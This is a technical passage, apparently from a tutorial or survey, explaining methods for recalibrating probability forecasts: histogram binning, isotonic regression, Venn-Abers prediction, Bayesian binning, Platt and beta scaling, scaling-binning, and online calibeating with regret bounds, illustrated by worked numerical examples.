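| Calibration forecasts | n^(1/3) | Suggested bins | Guaranteed error, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 17 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 20,000 | 27 | 22 | 0.06 |

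Independence is often the weakest assumption. If 1,000 forecasts cover only 100 events, with ten near-identical forecasts of each, the estimation noise is about the same as with 100 outcomes, and the best number of bins falls from ten to about five. Neighbouring pixels in an image are also dependent. Viti and Holler replaced Hoeffding's inequality with one that allows for this dependence, and they report tight guarantees from as few as 50 images.

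The new cases may also differ from the old ones. If only the base rate changes, and cases with each outcome look as they did before, Sun and colleagues keep the old bins and multiply the odds of each corrected forecast by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. When the base rate falls from 50% to 10%, this ratio is 1/9, and a corrected forecast of 0.7 becomes 0.21. They simulated this change with 1,000 old cases and 100 new ones. On the new population, the old map had a Brier score of 0.029, a new map fitted to the 100 new cases scored 0.060, and the adjusted old map scored 0.013.

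### Why such guarantees need discrete outputs

Many recalibration maps are smooth and one-to-one, meaning that they send different forecasts to different numbers. An example is Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas proved that no one-to-one map can have a guarantee of this kind, however much calibration data there is.

In two hypothetical worlds, all forecasts are different. In the first, every event has a 50% chance of happening, whatever its forecast. In the second, a coin toss has decided in advance, for each possible forecast, whether events with that forecast always happen or never do. A calibration set looks the same in both worlds, a list of distinct forecasts with random zeros and ones beside them. A new forecast will differ from all the old ones, so we can't tell from the data which world it comes from. In the second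 world, a one-to-one map must return something close to 0 or 1 to be calibrated, but the data give no basis for choosing between them. Binning avoids this problem because its output only has to match the frequency across the whole bin. About half of the events in the bin happen in either world, so 0.5 is correct in both.

The proof shows that if a one-to-one map guarantees an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − α for every data distribution, then 2ε must be at least 0.5 − α. At 90% confidence, the guaranteed error therefore cannot be below 0.2. Gupta and colleagues proved this only for one-to-one maps and conjectured that it holds for every map with a few fitted parameters and continuous output. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) went further and showed that any method whose ECE is guaranteed to approach zero as data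 accumulate must concentrate its outputs on relatively few values.

The coin-toss world is contrived, and few people would reject a smooth map because of it. The problem arises partly from a definition of calibration that treats every exact forecast value separately. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example in which x is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an event happens exactly when x is between 0.25 and 0.75. Always forecasting 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If the forecast instead rises very slightly with x, each forecast value corresponds to a single x, which determines whether the event happens. The exact ECE then jumps from 0 to about 0.5, even though the forecasts have barely changed.

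Rossellini and colleagues propose judging calibration over ranges of forecasts instead, since a doctor who treats every patient with a forecast above 80% doesn't need to distinguish 73% from 74%. They add up outcome minus forecast for the cases in an interval, divide by the total number of cases, and take the largest absolute value over all intervals. Unlike the exact ECE, this measure can be estimated reliably from a finite sample even when no forecast repeats.

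### Jumps, ties and empty bins

Most practical complaints about binning come from its discrete outputs, which also make the guarantee possible. With bin edges at 0.7 and 0.8, raising a forecast from 0.69 to 0.71 may raise the corrected probability from 0.58 to 0.70, while raising the forecast further to 0.79 has no effect. Noise can also reverse the order of two forecasts. If two neighbouring bins have true frequencies of 0.65 and 0.75 and 100 outcomes each, the lower bin has the higher observed frequency about one time in twenty, and the more confident forecast then gets the lower corrected probability. Isotonic regression prevents such reversals, and Berta and colleagues found that smooth maps, which have no edges, generally did better than binning.

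Binning also erases the ranking inside each bin, though the overall loss is usually small. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that did not, counting ties as half. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues proved that using B bins lowers the AUC by at most an amount of order 1/B. For evenly spread, calibrated forecasts the loss is only 1/(3B²), so ten bins reduce the AUC from 0.833 to 0.830. But the ties can fall where the ranking matters. A charity that can afford to write to only 2% of its list can't use ten equal-count bins to pick those people, because everyone in the top tenth gets the same probability. It should choose people by their original scores and use the corrected probabilities to decide whether a letter is worth its cost. Pulling each corrected probability towards its original forecast also restores the order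 within a bin.

Ten equal-width bins would leave seven empty on the record of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and a new forecast of 0.75 would fall in one of them. The data don't determine a value for an empty bin, and the definition in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) allows any value there. Pseudo-counts centred on the original forecast give a sensible default, because they leave the forecast unchanged when the bin has no outcomes.

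Equal-count bins avoid empty bins but handle repeated forecasts poorly. The 400 forecasts of 0.9 would fill four of ten groups, and no edge can separate them. Breaking the ties at random would give identical forecasts four different corrections. Merging the four groups, and likewise those at 0.6 and 0.2, restores the three natural bins. A new forecast of 0.75 then becomes 0.5 if the user's choice of edge puts it in the bin for 0.6, or 0.7 if it puts it in the bin for 0.9.

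## Maps that adapt to the data: isotonic regression, averaged bins and fitted curves

In histogram binning, the user chooses the bins. Isotonic regression determines the bin edges from the data, Bayesian binning averages over many sets of bins, and fitted curves such as Platt scaling use no bins.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher forecast never gets a lower corrected probability. Among all maps with this property, it finds the one with the lowest Brier score on the calibration set. Zadrozny and Elkan proposed it for recalibration in 2002, but the usual algorithm, *pool adjacent violators*, dates from a 1955 paper by Ayer and colleagues.

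Suppose that five events, sorted from the lowest forecast to the highest, had the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.

1. Put each outcome in a block of its own, with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.
2. Find two neighbouring blocks whose values fall. Here the second block has 1 and the third has 0.
3. Merge them and give the new block its average, 0.5.
4. Repeat until no values fall. The values are now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, so the algorithm stops.

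A merger can create a new violation. With the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, the first merger gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 1. The fourth value is now lower than the third, so it must join the block, and the result is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1.

To see why merging is right, take two neighbouring blocks with frequencies a > b, and suppose a map gives them values p < q. Then p < a or q > b, since otherwise p ≥ a > b ≥ q. Moving p slightly up towards a in the first case, or q slightly down towards b in the second, would lower the loss without breaking the order. The best map therefore has p = q, and the best shared value is the frequency of the merged block.

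This argument relies only on the fact that the Brier score falls as a forecast moves towards the observed frequency. Other proper scoring rules share that property. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (Brümmer and du Preez, 2013) proves that the same map minimizes all of them, under mild regularity conditions. Minimizing log loss therefore gives the same isotonic map as minimizing the Brier score. The algorithm is also fast, because once the forecasts are sorted, its running time grows only in proportion to their number (*Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models*, 2024).

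Isotonic regression produces a histogram whose bin edges are determined by the data. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) points out that it has no settings to tune. In the record, the frequencies 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 already rise with the forecasts, so isotonic regression returns them unchanged. It gives no value for a forecast of 0.75. Brümmer and du Preez suggest interpolating between the fitted points, which gives 0.6. For a forecast outside the range of the calibration set, Viti and Holler use the nearest fitted value, so 0.95 would become 0.7.

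### Overfitting and false certainty

The isotonic map is optimal only on the data used to fit it, as *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) notes about its own tests of speaker recognition. For actual use, Brümmer and du Preez prefer smooth curves. They fit an isotonic map to the test data afterwards to measure how much a better non-decreasing map could have improved the results.

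In the five-outcome example, three of the five corrected forecasts are 0 or 1, based on almost no evidence. Larger sets also produce 0s and 1s, because every forecast below the lowest one that preceded an event becomes 0, and every forecast above the highest one that preceded a non-event becomes 1.

Symmetry gives an estimate of how often these certainties are wrong. If n calibration cases and one new case are independent draws from the same population, with no two forecasts equal, then the event with the lowest forecast is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. It is therefore the new case with probability about 1/(n + 1), and the map then usually gives it a probability of 0. Likewise, the new case is the non-event with the highest forecast with probability about 1/(n + 1), and the map then usually gives it a probability of 1. With 1,000 calibration cases, roughly one new forecast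 in 500 will be a certainty that turns out wrong, and its log loss will be infinite.

Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They calibrated six classifiers on 1,000 people and tested them on about 44,000. The log loss after isotonic regression was infinite for all six. *Beyond ECE* (2026) uses a measure of risk that rises when confident predictions fail. By that measure, 11 of 15 data sets counted as risky after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling.

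The problem has little effect on the Brier score. If an event has a 2% chance of happening, forecasting 0 instead of 2% raises the expected score by only 0.0004.

One simple remedy, which a reviewer suggested to Vovk and colleagues, is to add two imaginary cases: an event with a forecast below all the others and a non-event with a forecast above them. The recalibrated probabilities for the five outcomes are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.67. Adding two cases changes the results drastically here because there are only five real ones, but the change would be slight with 1,000.

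### Centred isotonic regression and Venn-Abers prediction

The isotonic map's other oddity is its flat stretches. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (Oron and Flournoy, 2017) addresses them in dose-response studies, where doctors usually expect every increase in dose to raise the chance of a response. The method shrinks each merged block to a single point at the block's average dose and joins the points with straight lines.

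Suppose the forecasts in the five-outcome example were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Ordinary isotonic regression assigns 0.5 to every forecast from 0.3 to 0.5. The centred version puts one point at (0.4, 0.5) and joins it by straight lines to (0.1, 0) and (0.7, 1), so 0.3 maps to 0.33 and 0.5 maps to 0.67.

Oron and Flournoy justify this by arguing that, if the true frequencies rise, a reversal in the data means that the lower group's frequency came out too high by chance, the higher group's came out too low, or both. These errors largely cancel in the average of the two groups, so it is a good estimate for the middle of the block. At the ends of the block, a flat line is still too high on the left and too low on the right. In their simulations, the change substantially reduced the error at the small sample sizes of dose studies. It does not prevent false certainty, because the method deliberately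 leaves runs of 0s and 1s unchanged. *Piece-wise linear isotonic regression* (2026) instead places the points at the lower edge of each step.

*Venn-Abers prediction* deals with false certainty. For each new forecast, it fits isotonic regression twice, first with the new case added as a non-event and then as an event. The two fitted values at the new forecast, p₀ and p₁, form an interval. According to *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012), "Abers" comes from the initials of the 1955 paper's five authors.

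If we count a new forecast of 0.8 in the same example as a non-event, the outcomes become 0, 1, 0, 1, **0**, 1, and the algorithm gives it p₀ = 0.5. If we count it as an event, they become 0, 1, 0, 1, **1**, 1, and p₁ = 1. Plain isotonic regression would have given it a probability of 1.

Most users need one number. Vovk and colleagues choose the p whose extra loss, compared with the correct member of the pair, is the same whether or not the event happens. For log loss this gives

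p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁),

and for the Brier score

p = p₁ + p₀²/2 − p₁²/2.

In the example these are 0.67 and 0.625. The log-loss version cannot reach 0 or 1. With 480 non-events in the calibration set, its lowest possible value is 1/482.

The interval has a guarantee that needs no assumption about the shape of the map. If all cases are independent draws from the same distribution, the number computed with the outcome that actually occurs is perfectly calibrated. This is because, with the true outcome included, the new case is a random member of its block, and the block's value is the frequency of events in it. However, nobody knows in advance which of the two numbers that is, and merging them loses the guarantee.

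The width of the interval measures how far one extra case can move the fit, so *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats a width close to 1 as a sign of heavy overfitting. The interval shrinks to a point as data accumulate, according to *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025).

In the census experiment, merged Venn-Abers predictions had finite log loss for all six classifiers and a lower Brier score than isotonic regression for each. The Brier gains were small: for naive Bayes, the score was 0.1078 with merged Venn-Abers predictions and 0.1082 with isotonic regression, on the single-square scale.

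### Averaging over many binnings

*Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) presents Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ). BBQ builds many equal-count histograms with different numbers of bins, scores each one, and averages their corrected probabilities, using the scores as weights.

The score of a binning is its prior probability times the probability of the observed outcomes under that binning. BBQ treats all binnings as equally likely beforehand, so only the second factor matters. Because the true frequency in each bin is unknown, the calculation averages over its possible values. The formula is simplest in the forerunner by Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues, where every frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. A bin with k events and m non-events then contributes

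k! m! / (k + m + 1)!

and the score is the product over all bins.

Suppose that, of ten forecasts, one of the five lowest and four of the five highest preceded an event. With a uniform prior on each bin's event rate, a single bin of ten scores 5! × 5!/11! = 1/2,772. Two bins of five score (1! × 4!/6!)² = 1/900, about three times as much, so they get 75% of the weight. The estimate for a bin with k events and m non-events is (k + 1)/(k + m + 2), which adds one pseudo-count for each outcome. For a new forecast in the upper half, two bins give 5/7, or 0.71, and one bin gives 0.5. The weighted average is 0.66.

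If the halves had contained two and three events instead, two bins would have scored only 1/3,600 and the single bin would have had more weight. The score therefore penalizes unnecessary bins without a separate rule.

BBQ differs from this example in two ways. Its prior is worth two pseudo-counts in total, shared among the bins and centred on each bin's midpoint, so it pulls each bin's estimate weakly towards the original forecasts. It also considers only bin counts from a tenth of n^(1/3) to ten times n^(1/3), or 1 to 100 bins for 1,000 forecasts. BBQ's forerunner considers all 2^(n−1) possible sets of edges and uses dynamic programming to keep the computation manageable.

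Unlike isotonic regression, BBQ does not force the map to rise. This helped in a simulated problem where Naeini and colleagues used a badly chosen support vector machine (a classifier that separates two groups with a boundary and scores each case). The scores ranked the cases no better than chance, but some score ranges contained far more events than others. BBQ reached a Brier score of about 0.14, against 0.21 for isotonic regression. The two methods tied when the support vector machine suited the problem. Across 30 real data sets, their squared errors did not differ significantly, though BBQ had a lower ECE. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2022) takes an intermediate approach, averaging over maps that rise almost everywhere.

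### Platt scaling

Platt scaling assumes a shape for the map and fits two constants:

logit(corrected forecast) = a × logit(p) + b.

The slope a corrects forecasts that are too extreme (a below 1) or too close to 0.5 (a above 1). The intercept b corrects forecasts that are too high or too low overall, since adding b to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^b.

| Map | 0.1 becomes | 0.5 becomes | 0.9 becomes |
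|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| a = 1, b = −1 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

The earlier correction for a base rate that falls from 50% to 10% has an intercept of ln(1/9), about −2.2, and a slope of 1. Fixing the intercept b at 0 leaves only the slope to fit, and the version for several outcomes is called temperature scaling.

The two constants, the slope and intercept, can also be used to diagnose miscalibration. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* reports them for a tissue-image classifier at new hospitals. A slope below 1 means the classifier is overconfident. The paper estimates the intercept in a separate fit with the slope fixed at 1, so that the intercept measures only the overall shift.

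The best fit to the record is a = 0.473 and b = −0.192. It maps 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to exactly 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, because the three points happen to lie on a straight line in log-odds. These two constants therefore remove the whole calibration term. The fitted curve also maps every other probability, taking 0.75 to 0.58 and 0.99 to 0.88, whereas isotonic regression with clipping would map 0.99 to 0.7.

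The usual fit minimizes log loss on the calibration set. If the forecasts there separate events from non-events perfectly, the loss keeps falling as a grows, and the map turns into a step from 0 to 1. Platt prevented this by changing the target for events from 1 to (k + 1)/(k + 2) and the target for non-events from 0 to 1/(m + 2), where k is the number of events and m the number of non-events.

Platt designed the method for the raw scores of support vector machines, which can be any real number. Some later work, including *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026), applies the same formula directly to probabilities. This is a different and riskier map because no choice of constants makes 1/(1 + e^(Ap+B)) equal to p for every p, so it must distort forecasts that were already calibrated. A map on the log-odds can leave those forecasts unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0.

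A sigmoid can be the wrong shape even for the support vector machine scores that Platt designed it for. Vovk and colleagues point out that with enough training data, the scores of many support vector machines cluster around −1 and 1. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best sigmoid then assigns about 0.25 to one cluster and 0.75 to the other. Its log loss is 0.81 bits, compared with 0.72 for the true probabilities. More calibration data cannot remove this difference, but isotonic regression might if the order of the scores within each cluster still carries information.

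### Beta calibration and splines

*Beta calibration* adds one constant, so that the map can treat high and low forecasts differently:

logit(corrected forecast) = a × ln p − b × ln(1 − p) + c.

With a = b, this is Platt scaling. The parameter a controls the map for p near 0, where ln(1 − p) is almost zero, and b controls it for p near 1, where ln p is almost zero. Setting a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0 barely changes a forecast of 0.01 but lowers 0.99 to 0.91. That would suit a forecaster who is overconfident only when giving high probabilities.

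The name comes from the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. If the forecasts for events follow one beta distribution and those for non-events follow another, Bayes' rule gives exactly this formula. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) fits all three constants in its experiments, though the software also offers simpler versions.

A *spline* is a curve made of simple pieces that join at chosen points, called knots. A simple one could use one slope for negative log-odds and another for positive log-odds, which takes three constants, like beta calibration. More knots let the curve follow more complicated errors. Many spline methods also penalize bends. On the log-odds scale, a very heavy penalty leaves a straight line, which is Platt scaling, while a light one lets the curve fit individual outcomes too closely. The penalty therefore controls the map's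 flexibility, as the number of bins does in a histogram. Oron and Flournoy warn that increasing splines work well on large samples but often fail to converge on small ones.

### Fitting a curve, then binning its outputs

Fitted curves need little data, but nobody can guarantee their calibration. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, argue that the usual measurements also understate the curves' calibration error. Measuring the error of a map with continuous output requires bins, and errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. The binned error is therefore at most the true error, and they construct a case in which it is zero although the true error is 0.49.

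Kumar and colleagues also tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After Platt scaling on 20,000 images, the error measured with 15 bins was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as large. Finer bins also introduce bias, because chance alone produces gaps between forecast and frequency. For maps with discrete outputs, they recommend subtracting f(1 − f)/(n_b − 1) from each bin's squared gap. This lowers the record's calibration term from 0.022 to 0.021.

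Their *scaling-binning* method produces a map whose error is measurable.

1. Fit a curve, such as Platt scaling, to one part of the calibration set.
2. Sort the curve's outputs on a second part and cut them into B bins of equal count.
3. For each bin, average the curve's outputs on a third part. Return that average for every new forecast that falls in the bin.

The third step averages the fitted values in each bin, which gives a far less noisy average than using the outcomes, as histogram binning does. With ten bins and calibrated, evenly spread forecasts, the variance within a bin is about 1/6 for outcomes and 1/1,200 for fitted values.

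Histogram binning with B bins needs on the order of B/ε² cases to reduce the calibration error (here the square root of the calibration term) to ε. Scaling-binning needs only on the order of B + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 bins and ε = 0.02, these expressions equal 250,000 and 2,600, but they omit unknown constants, so they are useful only for comparing the two methods. The guarantee for scaling-binning is also relative to the chosen family of curves. If no curve in that family fits well, the binned version may not either.

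With 1,000 calibration images and 100 bins, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, when each class had its own map. For the top prediction on ImageNet, the error was nearly five times lower. But for the top prediction on CIFAR-10, histogram binning had the lower error with fewer than about 30 bins. Kumar and colleagues advise trying both methods. They found that using all the data for all three steps worked better than splitting it, although their proof requires the split.

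Someone who only wants a low Brier score has little reason to bin the predictions from a good curve. If the curve is right, grouping its predictions into ten bins raises the score by about 0.0008.

### When two constants beat a flexible map

A map's expected squared error is the sum of its squared bias and its variance. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because the map's assumed shape doesn't match the true frequencies. Variance comes from fitting the map to a limited number of outcomes. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) describes the choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression in these terms: Platt scaling needs less data if the sigmoid shape is right, but it is biased if that shape is wrong.

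The size of the trade-off is easy to estimate when forecasts are evenly spread and already calibrated. Platt scaling then has no bias, and by the standard variance formula for fitted constants, it raises the expected Brier score by about 0.32/n. A histogram with n^(1/3) bins raises it by 0.25/n^(2/3). For isotonic regression, the usual large-sample approximation gives an increase of about 0.19/n^(2/3).

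| Calibration forecasts | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | n^(1/3) bins | Misfit at which Platt and isotonic tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0032 | 0.0090 | 0.0116 | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0019 | 0.0025 | 4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 2 points |

The last column shows how far the sigmoid can typically be from the true frequencies, in percentage points, before isotonic regression becomes the better choice. With 100 past forecasts, the sigmoid can be off by 7 points and still be more accurate than isotonic regression, but with 10,000, an error of 3 points is enough to make it less accurate. Beta calibration has one more constant to estimate, so its variance is slightly higher, but it helps if the errors at the two ends differ.

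In the census experiment, with 1,000 calibration cases, isotonic regression had a lower Brier score than Platt scaling for five of the six classifiers. The exception was the neural network, 0.1144 against 0.1131. The largest gap was for naive Bayes, 0.1082 against 0.1168, which implies that Platt scaling's sigmoid was off by at least 9 percentage points. Some of that misfit may be avoidable, since Vovk and colleagues applied the sigmoid to the classifier's probabilities rather than their log-odds.

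## Correcting forecasts online with running bin averages

Histogram binning, isotonic regression and Platt scaling all need a calibration set, which a new forecaster doesn't have. Foster and Hart give an online method that doesn't need one. It replaces a forecast of b with the fraction of earlier forecasts of b for which the event happened. In effect, this is histogram binning with one bin per distinct forecast value, refitted after every outcome. Its guarantee does not require independent outcomes or stable frequencies.

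### Six steps in one bin

For each number the forecaster has used, the method stores a count n and an average a.

1. The forecaster announces b.
2. If b has come up before, answer with the average stored for b. If it is new, any answer will do, and b itself is the natural choice.
3. When the outcome y arrives, raise n by one and add (y − a)/n to the average.

Suppose the first six events given 0.9 have the outcomes 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

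| Occasion | Answer | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.563 | 0.810 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Total | | | 1.844 | 1.660 |

So far the correction has made things worse, mostly because the third answer was a certainty based on only two outcomes. By the sixth occasion, the answers are more sensible than 0.9.

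The method uses the forecast b only to find the right bin, so forecasts need not be numbers. Foster and Hart point out that "a nice day" would work as well. A doctor's "unlikely" or "likely" would too. The record must keep the original forecasts, though, because two bins can have the same average, in which case the corrected number doesn't identify the bin.

### The online variance formula

In hindsight, the best fixed forecast for a bin is its final frequency. Here, forecasting that frequency, 4/6, every time would have given a total squared error of 6 × (4/6) × (2/6) = 1.333. The refinement term is the sum of these hindsight errors over all bins, divided by the number of forecasts. Foster and Hart use the term *calibeating* for an online method that gets its Brier score down to another forecaster's refinement term, up to an error that vanishes with time, because the method then beats that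 forecaster by the calibration term.

The running average cost 1.844, which is 0.510 more than the hindsight answer. To bound this excess, let Sₙ be the sum of squared differences between the first n outcomes and their mean. Let dₙ be the difference between the nth outcome and the mean of the n − 1 before it, which is exactly the error of the running average on that occasion. Now measure everything from that earlier mean. The earlier outcomes then average zero, the new outcome is dₙ, and the new mean is dₙ/n. A sum of squares around the mean equals the plain sum of squares minus n times the squared mean, so

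Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + dₙ² − n(dₙ/n)² = Sₙ₋₁ + (1 − 1/n)dₙ².

Applying this repeatedly gives the online variance formula:

Sₙ = Σ (1 − 1/i) dᵢ².

On the ith occasion the running average incurs a loss of dᵢ², while the hindsight loss rises by (1 − 1/i)dᵢ². The excess from that occasion is therefore dᵢ²/i, so a mistake of a given size adds less excess the later it comes. In the example the excesses are 0.010, 0, 0.333, 0.028, 0.113 and 0.027, which total 0.510 (allowing for rounding).

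No error can exceed 1, so a bin with n forecasts has an excess of at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is at most ln n + 1. With D distinct forecasts and t events in all,

0 ≤ online Brier score − refinement term ≤ D(ln t + 1)/t.

The proof requires no assumptions about how the outcomes are generated, so the bound holds even if an opponent who knows the method chooses both the forecasts and the outcomes, and even if the frequencies in the bins never converge.

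The inequality on the left means that the running average never scores below the refinement term, which is a limitation. No fixed map can do so on a given record either, but a map that changes over time could in principle do so by following a trend.

### What the guarantee is worth on 1,000 forecasts

The record of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 has three distinct forecasts, so the bound is 3 × (ln 1,000 + 1)/1,000 = 0.0237. Perfect recalibration would gain only 0.022, so this bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. Foster and Hart prove a slightly tighter version with ln(t/D) in place of ln t, which gives a bound of 0.0204 and a guaranteed gain of less than 0.002. With 100,000 forecasts in the same proportions, the simpler bound falls to 0.0004.

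A small change to the method makes the guarantee useful much earlier. Foster and Hart pull each running average towards the centre of the possible forecasts, with a weight of 1/n on the nth occasion. For yes-or-no events, if k of the n − 1 earlier events happened, the answer becomes

(k + 1/2)/n,

which amounts to starting every bin with half an event and half a non-event. Every outcome is exactly 1/2 away from the centre, whereas it can be almost 1 away from a running average, and the proof turns this into a bound four times smaller. On 1,000 forecasts the excess is then at most 0.0059, so at least 0.016 of the possible 0.022 is certain.

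Ordinary outcomes are also much kinder than the worst case. Suppose the events in a bin are independent and each happens with probability f. An average of i − 1 outcomes has variance f(1 − f)/(i − 1), so the plain running average is expected to lose

f(1 − f) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) + (f − b)²

more than someone who knew f from the start. The last part comes from the first answer, which was b. At the recorded frequencies the three bins lose 1.42, 1.58 and 1.33, or 4.33 in total. The expected Brier score is therefore about 0.226, against 0.244 for the raw forecasts and 0.222 for the correct numbers. The method gets about four fifths of the available improvement while learning the corrections as it goes.

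The running average improves on the raw forecast sooner when the forecaster is further off. In each bin, the loss added by having to learn the average grows logarithmically with the number of forecasts, while the loss removed by the correction grows linearly. In expectation, the running average overtakes the raw forecast after about 20 occasions for 0.9, which was off by 20 percentage points. For 0.2 and 0.6, which were off by 10 points, it takes about 110 and 140 occasions respectively. A forecaster with many rarely used numbers and small errors might wait years for any benefit.

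Shrinking the running averages towards the original forecast shortens the wait before the correction helps. If each bin starts with m = 10 pseudo-counts at b, the expected score on the record falls to about 0.224, which roughly halves the score added by learning. The guarantee still holds because the variance formula also works with pseudo-counts. They add at most m(f − b)² to the bound on a bin's total excess, where f is now the bin's final frequency. For the 0.9 bin, that is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, spread over 400 forecasts.

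### Too many distinct forecasts

The bound grows with D, and an example of Foster and Hart's shows that this is not just a weakness of the proof. The forecaster uses each number exactly twice, and the event happens only the second time. Each bin then holds one event and one non-event, so the refinement term is 1/4. But the running average is 0 at each number's second use, when the event happens, so its Brier score is at least 1/2 however long the sequence runs. The method therefore requires D to grow more slowly than t.

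If no forecast ever repeats, the refinement term is zero, so calibeating would require perfect foresight. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) point out in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* that no method can come close to perfect foresight when the events are fair coin tosses. A program that prints its probabilities to six decimals comes close to never repeating a forecast.

The remedy is to round the forecasts before sorting them into bins, say to the nearest tenth. The trade-off is the same as in histogram binning, but the best number of bins is lower online. For evenly spread, calibrated forecasts, the lost detail is still about 1/(12D²), but the noise rises from D/(6t) to about D/(6t) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(t/D − 1)). It rises because the online score includes the poor early forecasts, which are not part of a batch map's score. With 1,000 forecasts, the total is smallest at about six bins,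 where it is 0.008. It is 0.0095 with ten bins, the best number for a map fitted to 1,000 past forecasts, and 0.030 with fifty.

Foster and Hart show that rounding each answer by up to δ can add up to 2δ to the Brier score of a yes-or-no event. Rounding to the nearest tenth can therefore add up to 0.1, far more than recalibration usually gains. An increase that large requires outcomes that consistently go against the rounding. When events are independent and the running average is close to the true frequency, the expected increase is only about δ², or at most 0.0025 for tenths. Rounding to whole percentages makes it negligible. There is no reason to round the stored averages, only the numbers shown to people.

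### A separate learner for each bin

*Calibeating Made Simple* replaces the variance argument with a more general one. The *regret* of an online method is its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In the six-step example, the running average has a regret of 0.510. The refinement term is made up of the losses of the best fixed answer in each bin, so the method's total excess loss over it is the sum of its regrets in the bins.

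Any method with slowly growing regret can therefore take the place of the running average. Start a fresh copy whenever the forecaster uses a new number, and show each copy only the outcomes in its own bin. If a copy's regret after n rounds is at most α(n), and α grows ever more slowly, the total excess is at most

D × α(t/D),

since the sum over bins is largest when all the bins are equally full. The running average is the learner known as *follow the leader*, which always gives the fixed answer that would have done best so far. For the Brier score its regret is at most ln n + 1, which returns the earlier bound in its sharper form.

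Because the argument is general, decades of results on regret apply without new proofs. Under log loss, for instance, one can use a learner that never outputs exactly 0 or 1.

*Calibeating Made Simple* also proves that no method can do substantially better. An opponent can draw a difficult sequence of outcomes independently for each bin, so that nothing learned in one bin helps in another. The total excess is then at least D times the smallest regret that any method can guarantee over t/D rounds. For the Brier score, this is of order D ln(t/D), the same as the upper bound.

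In Foster and Hart's proof for a single bin, a hidden rate is drawn at random from a range close to one half, and each event then happens independently at that rate. The sequence is difficult because the forecaster has to learn the rate from the outcomes. Even with the best possible estimate, this adds about 1/(4i) to the expected squared error on the ith occasion, or about (ln t)/4 in total over t occasions. Starting each bin with half an event and half a non-event gives a worst-case total of about the same size, so no other method can do much better in a single bin.

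The lower bound assumes that the bins are unrelated. But real forecasters who are overconfident at 0.9 are usually overconfident at 0.8 too, so a method that shares evidence between bins, such as a sigmoid with two constants, can learn both corrections at once. This method loses the guarantee for forecasters whose errors don't fit the curve.

### Several forecasters at once

Suppose N forecasters each announce a probability before every event, and we want a Brier score no higher than any forecaster's refinement term. Foster and Hart's first solution is to make a bin for each combination of forecasts. If one forecaster says 0.9 and another says 0.6, the new forecast is the event's past frequency on occasions when they gave that same pair of forecasts. Splitting bins never raises the refinement term, so a forecast that calibeats the joint bins also calibeats each forecaster.

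Joint bins can do much better than the best forecaster. Suppose two forecasters each say 0.4 or 0.6, and an event happens exactly when they disagree. If all four combinations are equally common, each forecaster alone is useless, with a refinement term of 0.25, yet the joint bins predict perfectly. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Two forecasters who use the eleven numbers 0, 0.1, …, 1 need 121 bins, and five need 161,051. After 100,000 events, the bound is still 0.015 for two forecasters and too large to be informative for five.

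A more efficient solution is to calibeat each forecaster separately and then combine the N corrected forecasts. Foster and Hart had suggested this in a remark, and *Calibeating Made Simple* works out how little error it adds. Combining the forecasts is a standard problem called *prediction with expert advice*. One simple rule is to predict their weighted average, giving each corrected forecaster the weight e^(−L/2), where L is its total squared error so far.

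To see why this works, note that e^(−(p−y)²/2) is a concave function of p between 0 and 1. The value at the weighted average is therefore at least the weighted average of the values. Multiplying over all rounds gives

e^(−(loss of the combination)/2) ≥ (1/N) Σ e^(−Lₙ/2) ≥ (1/N) e^(−(smallest L)/2),

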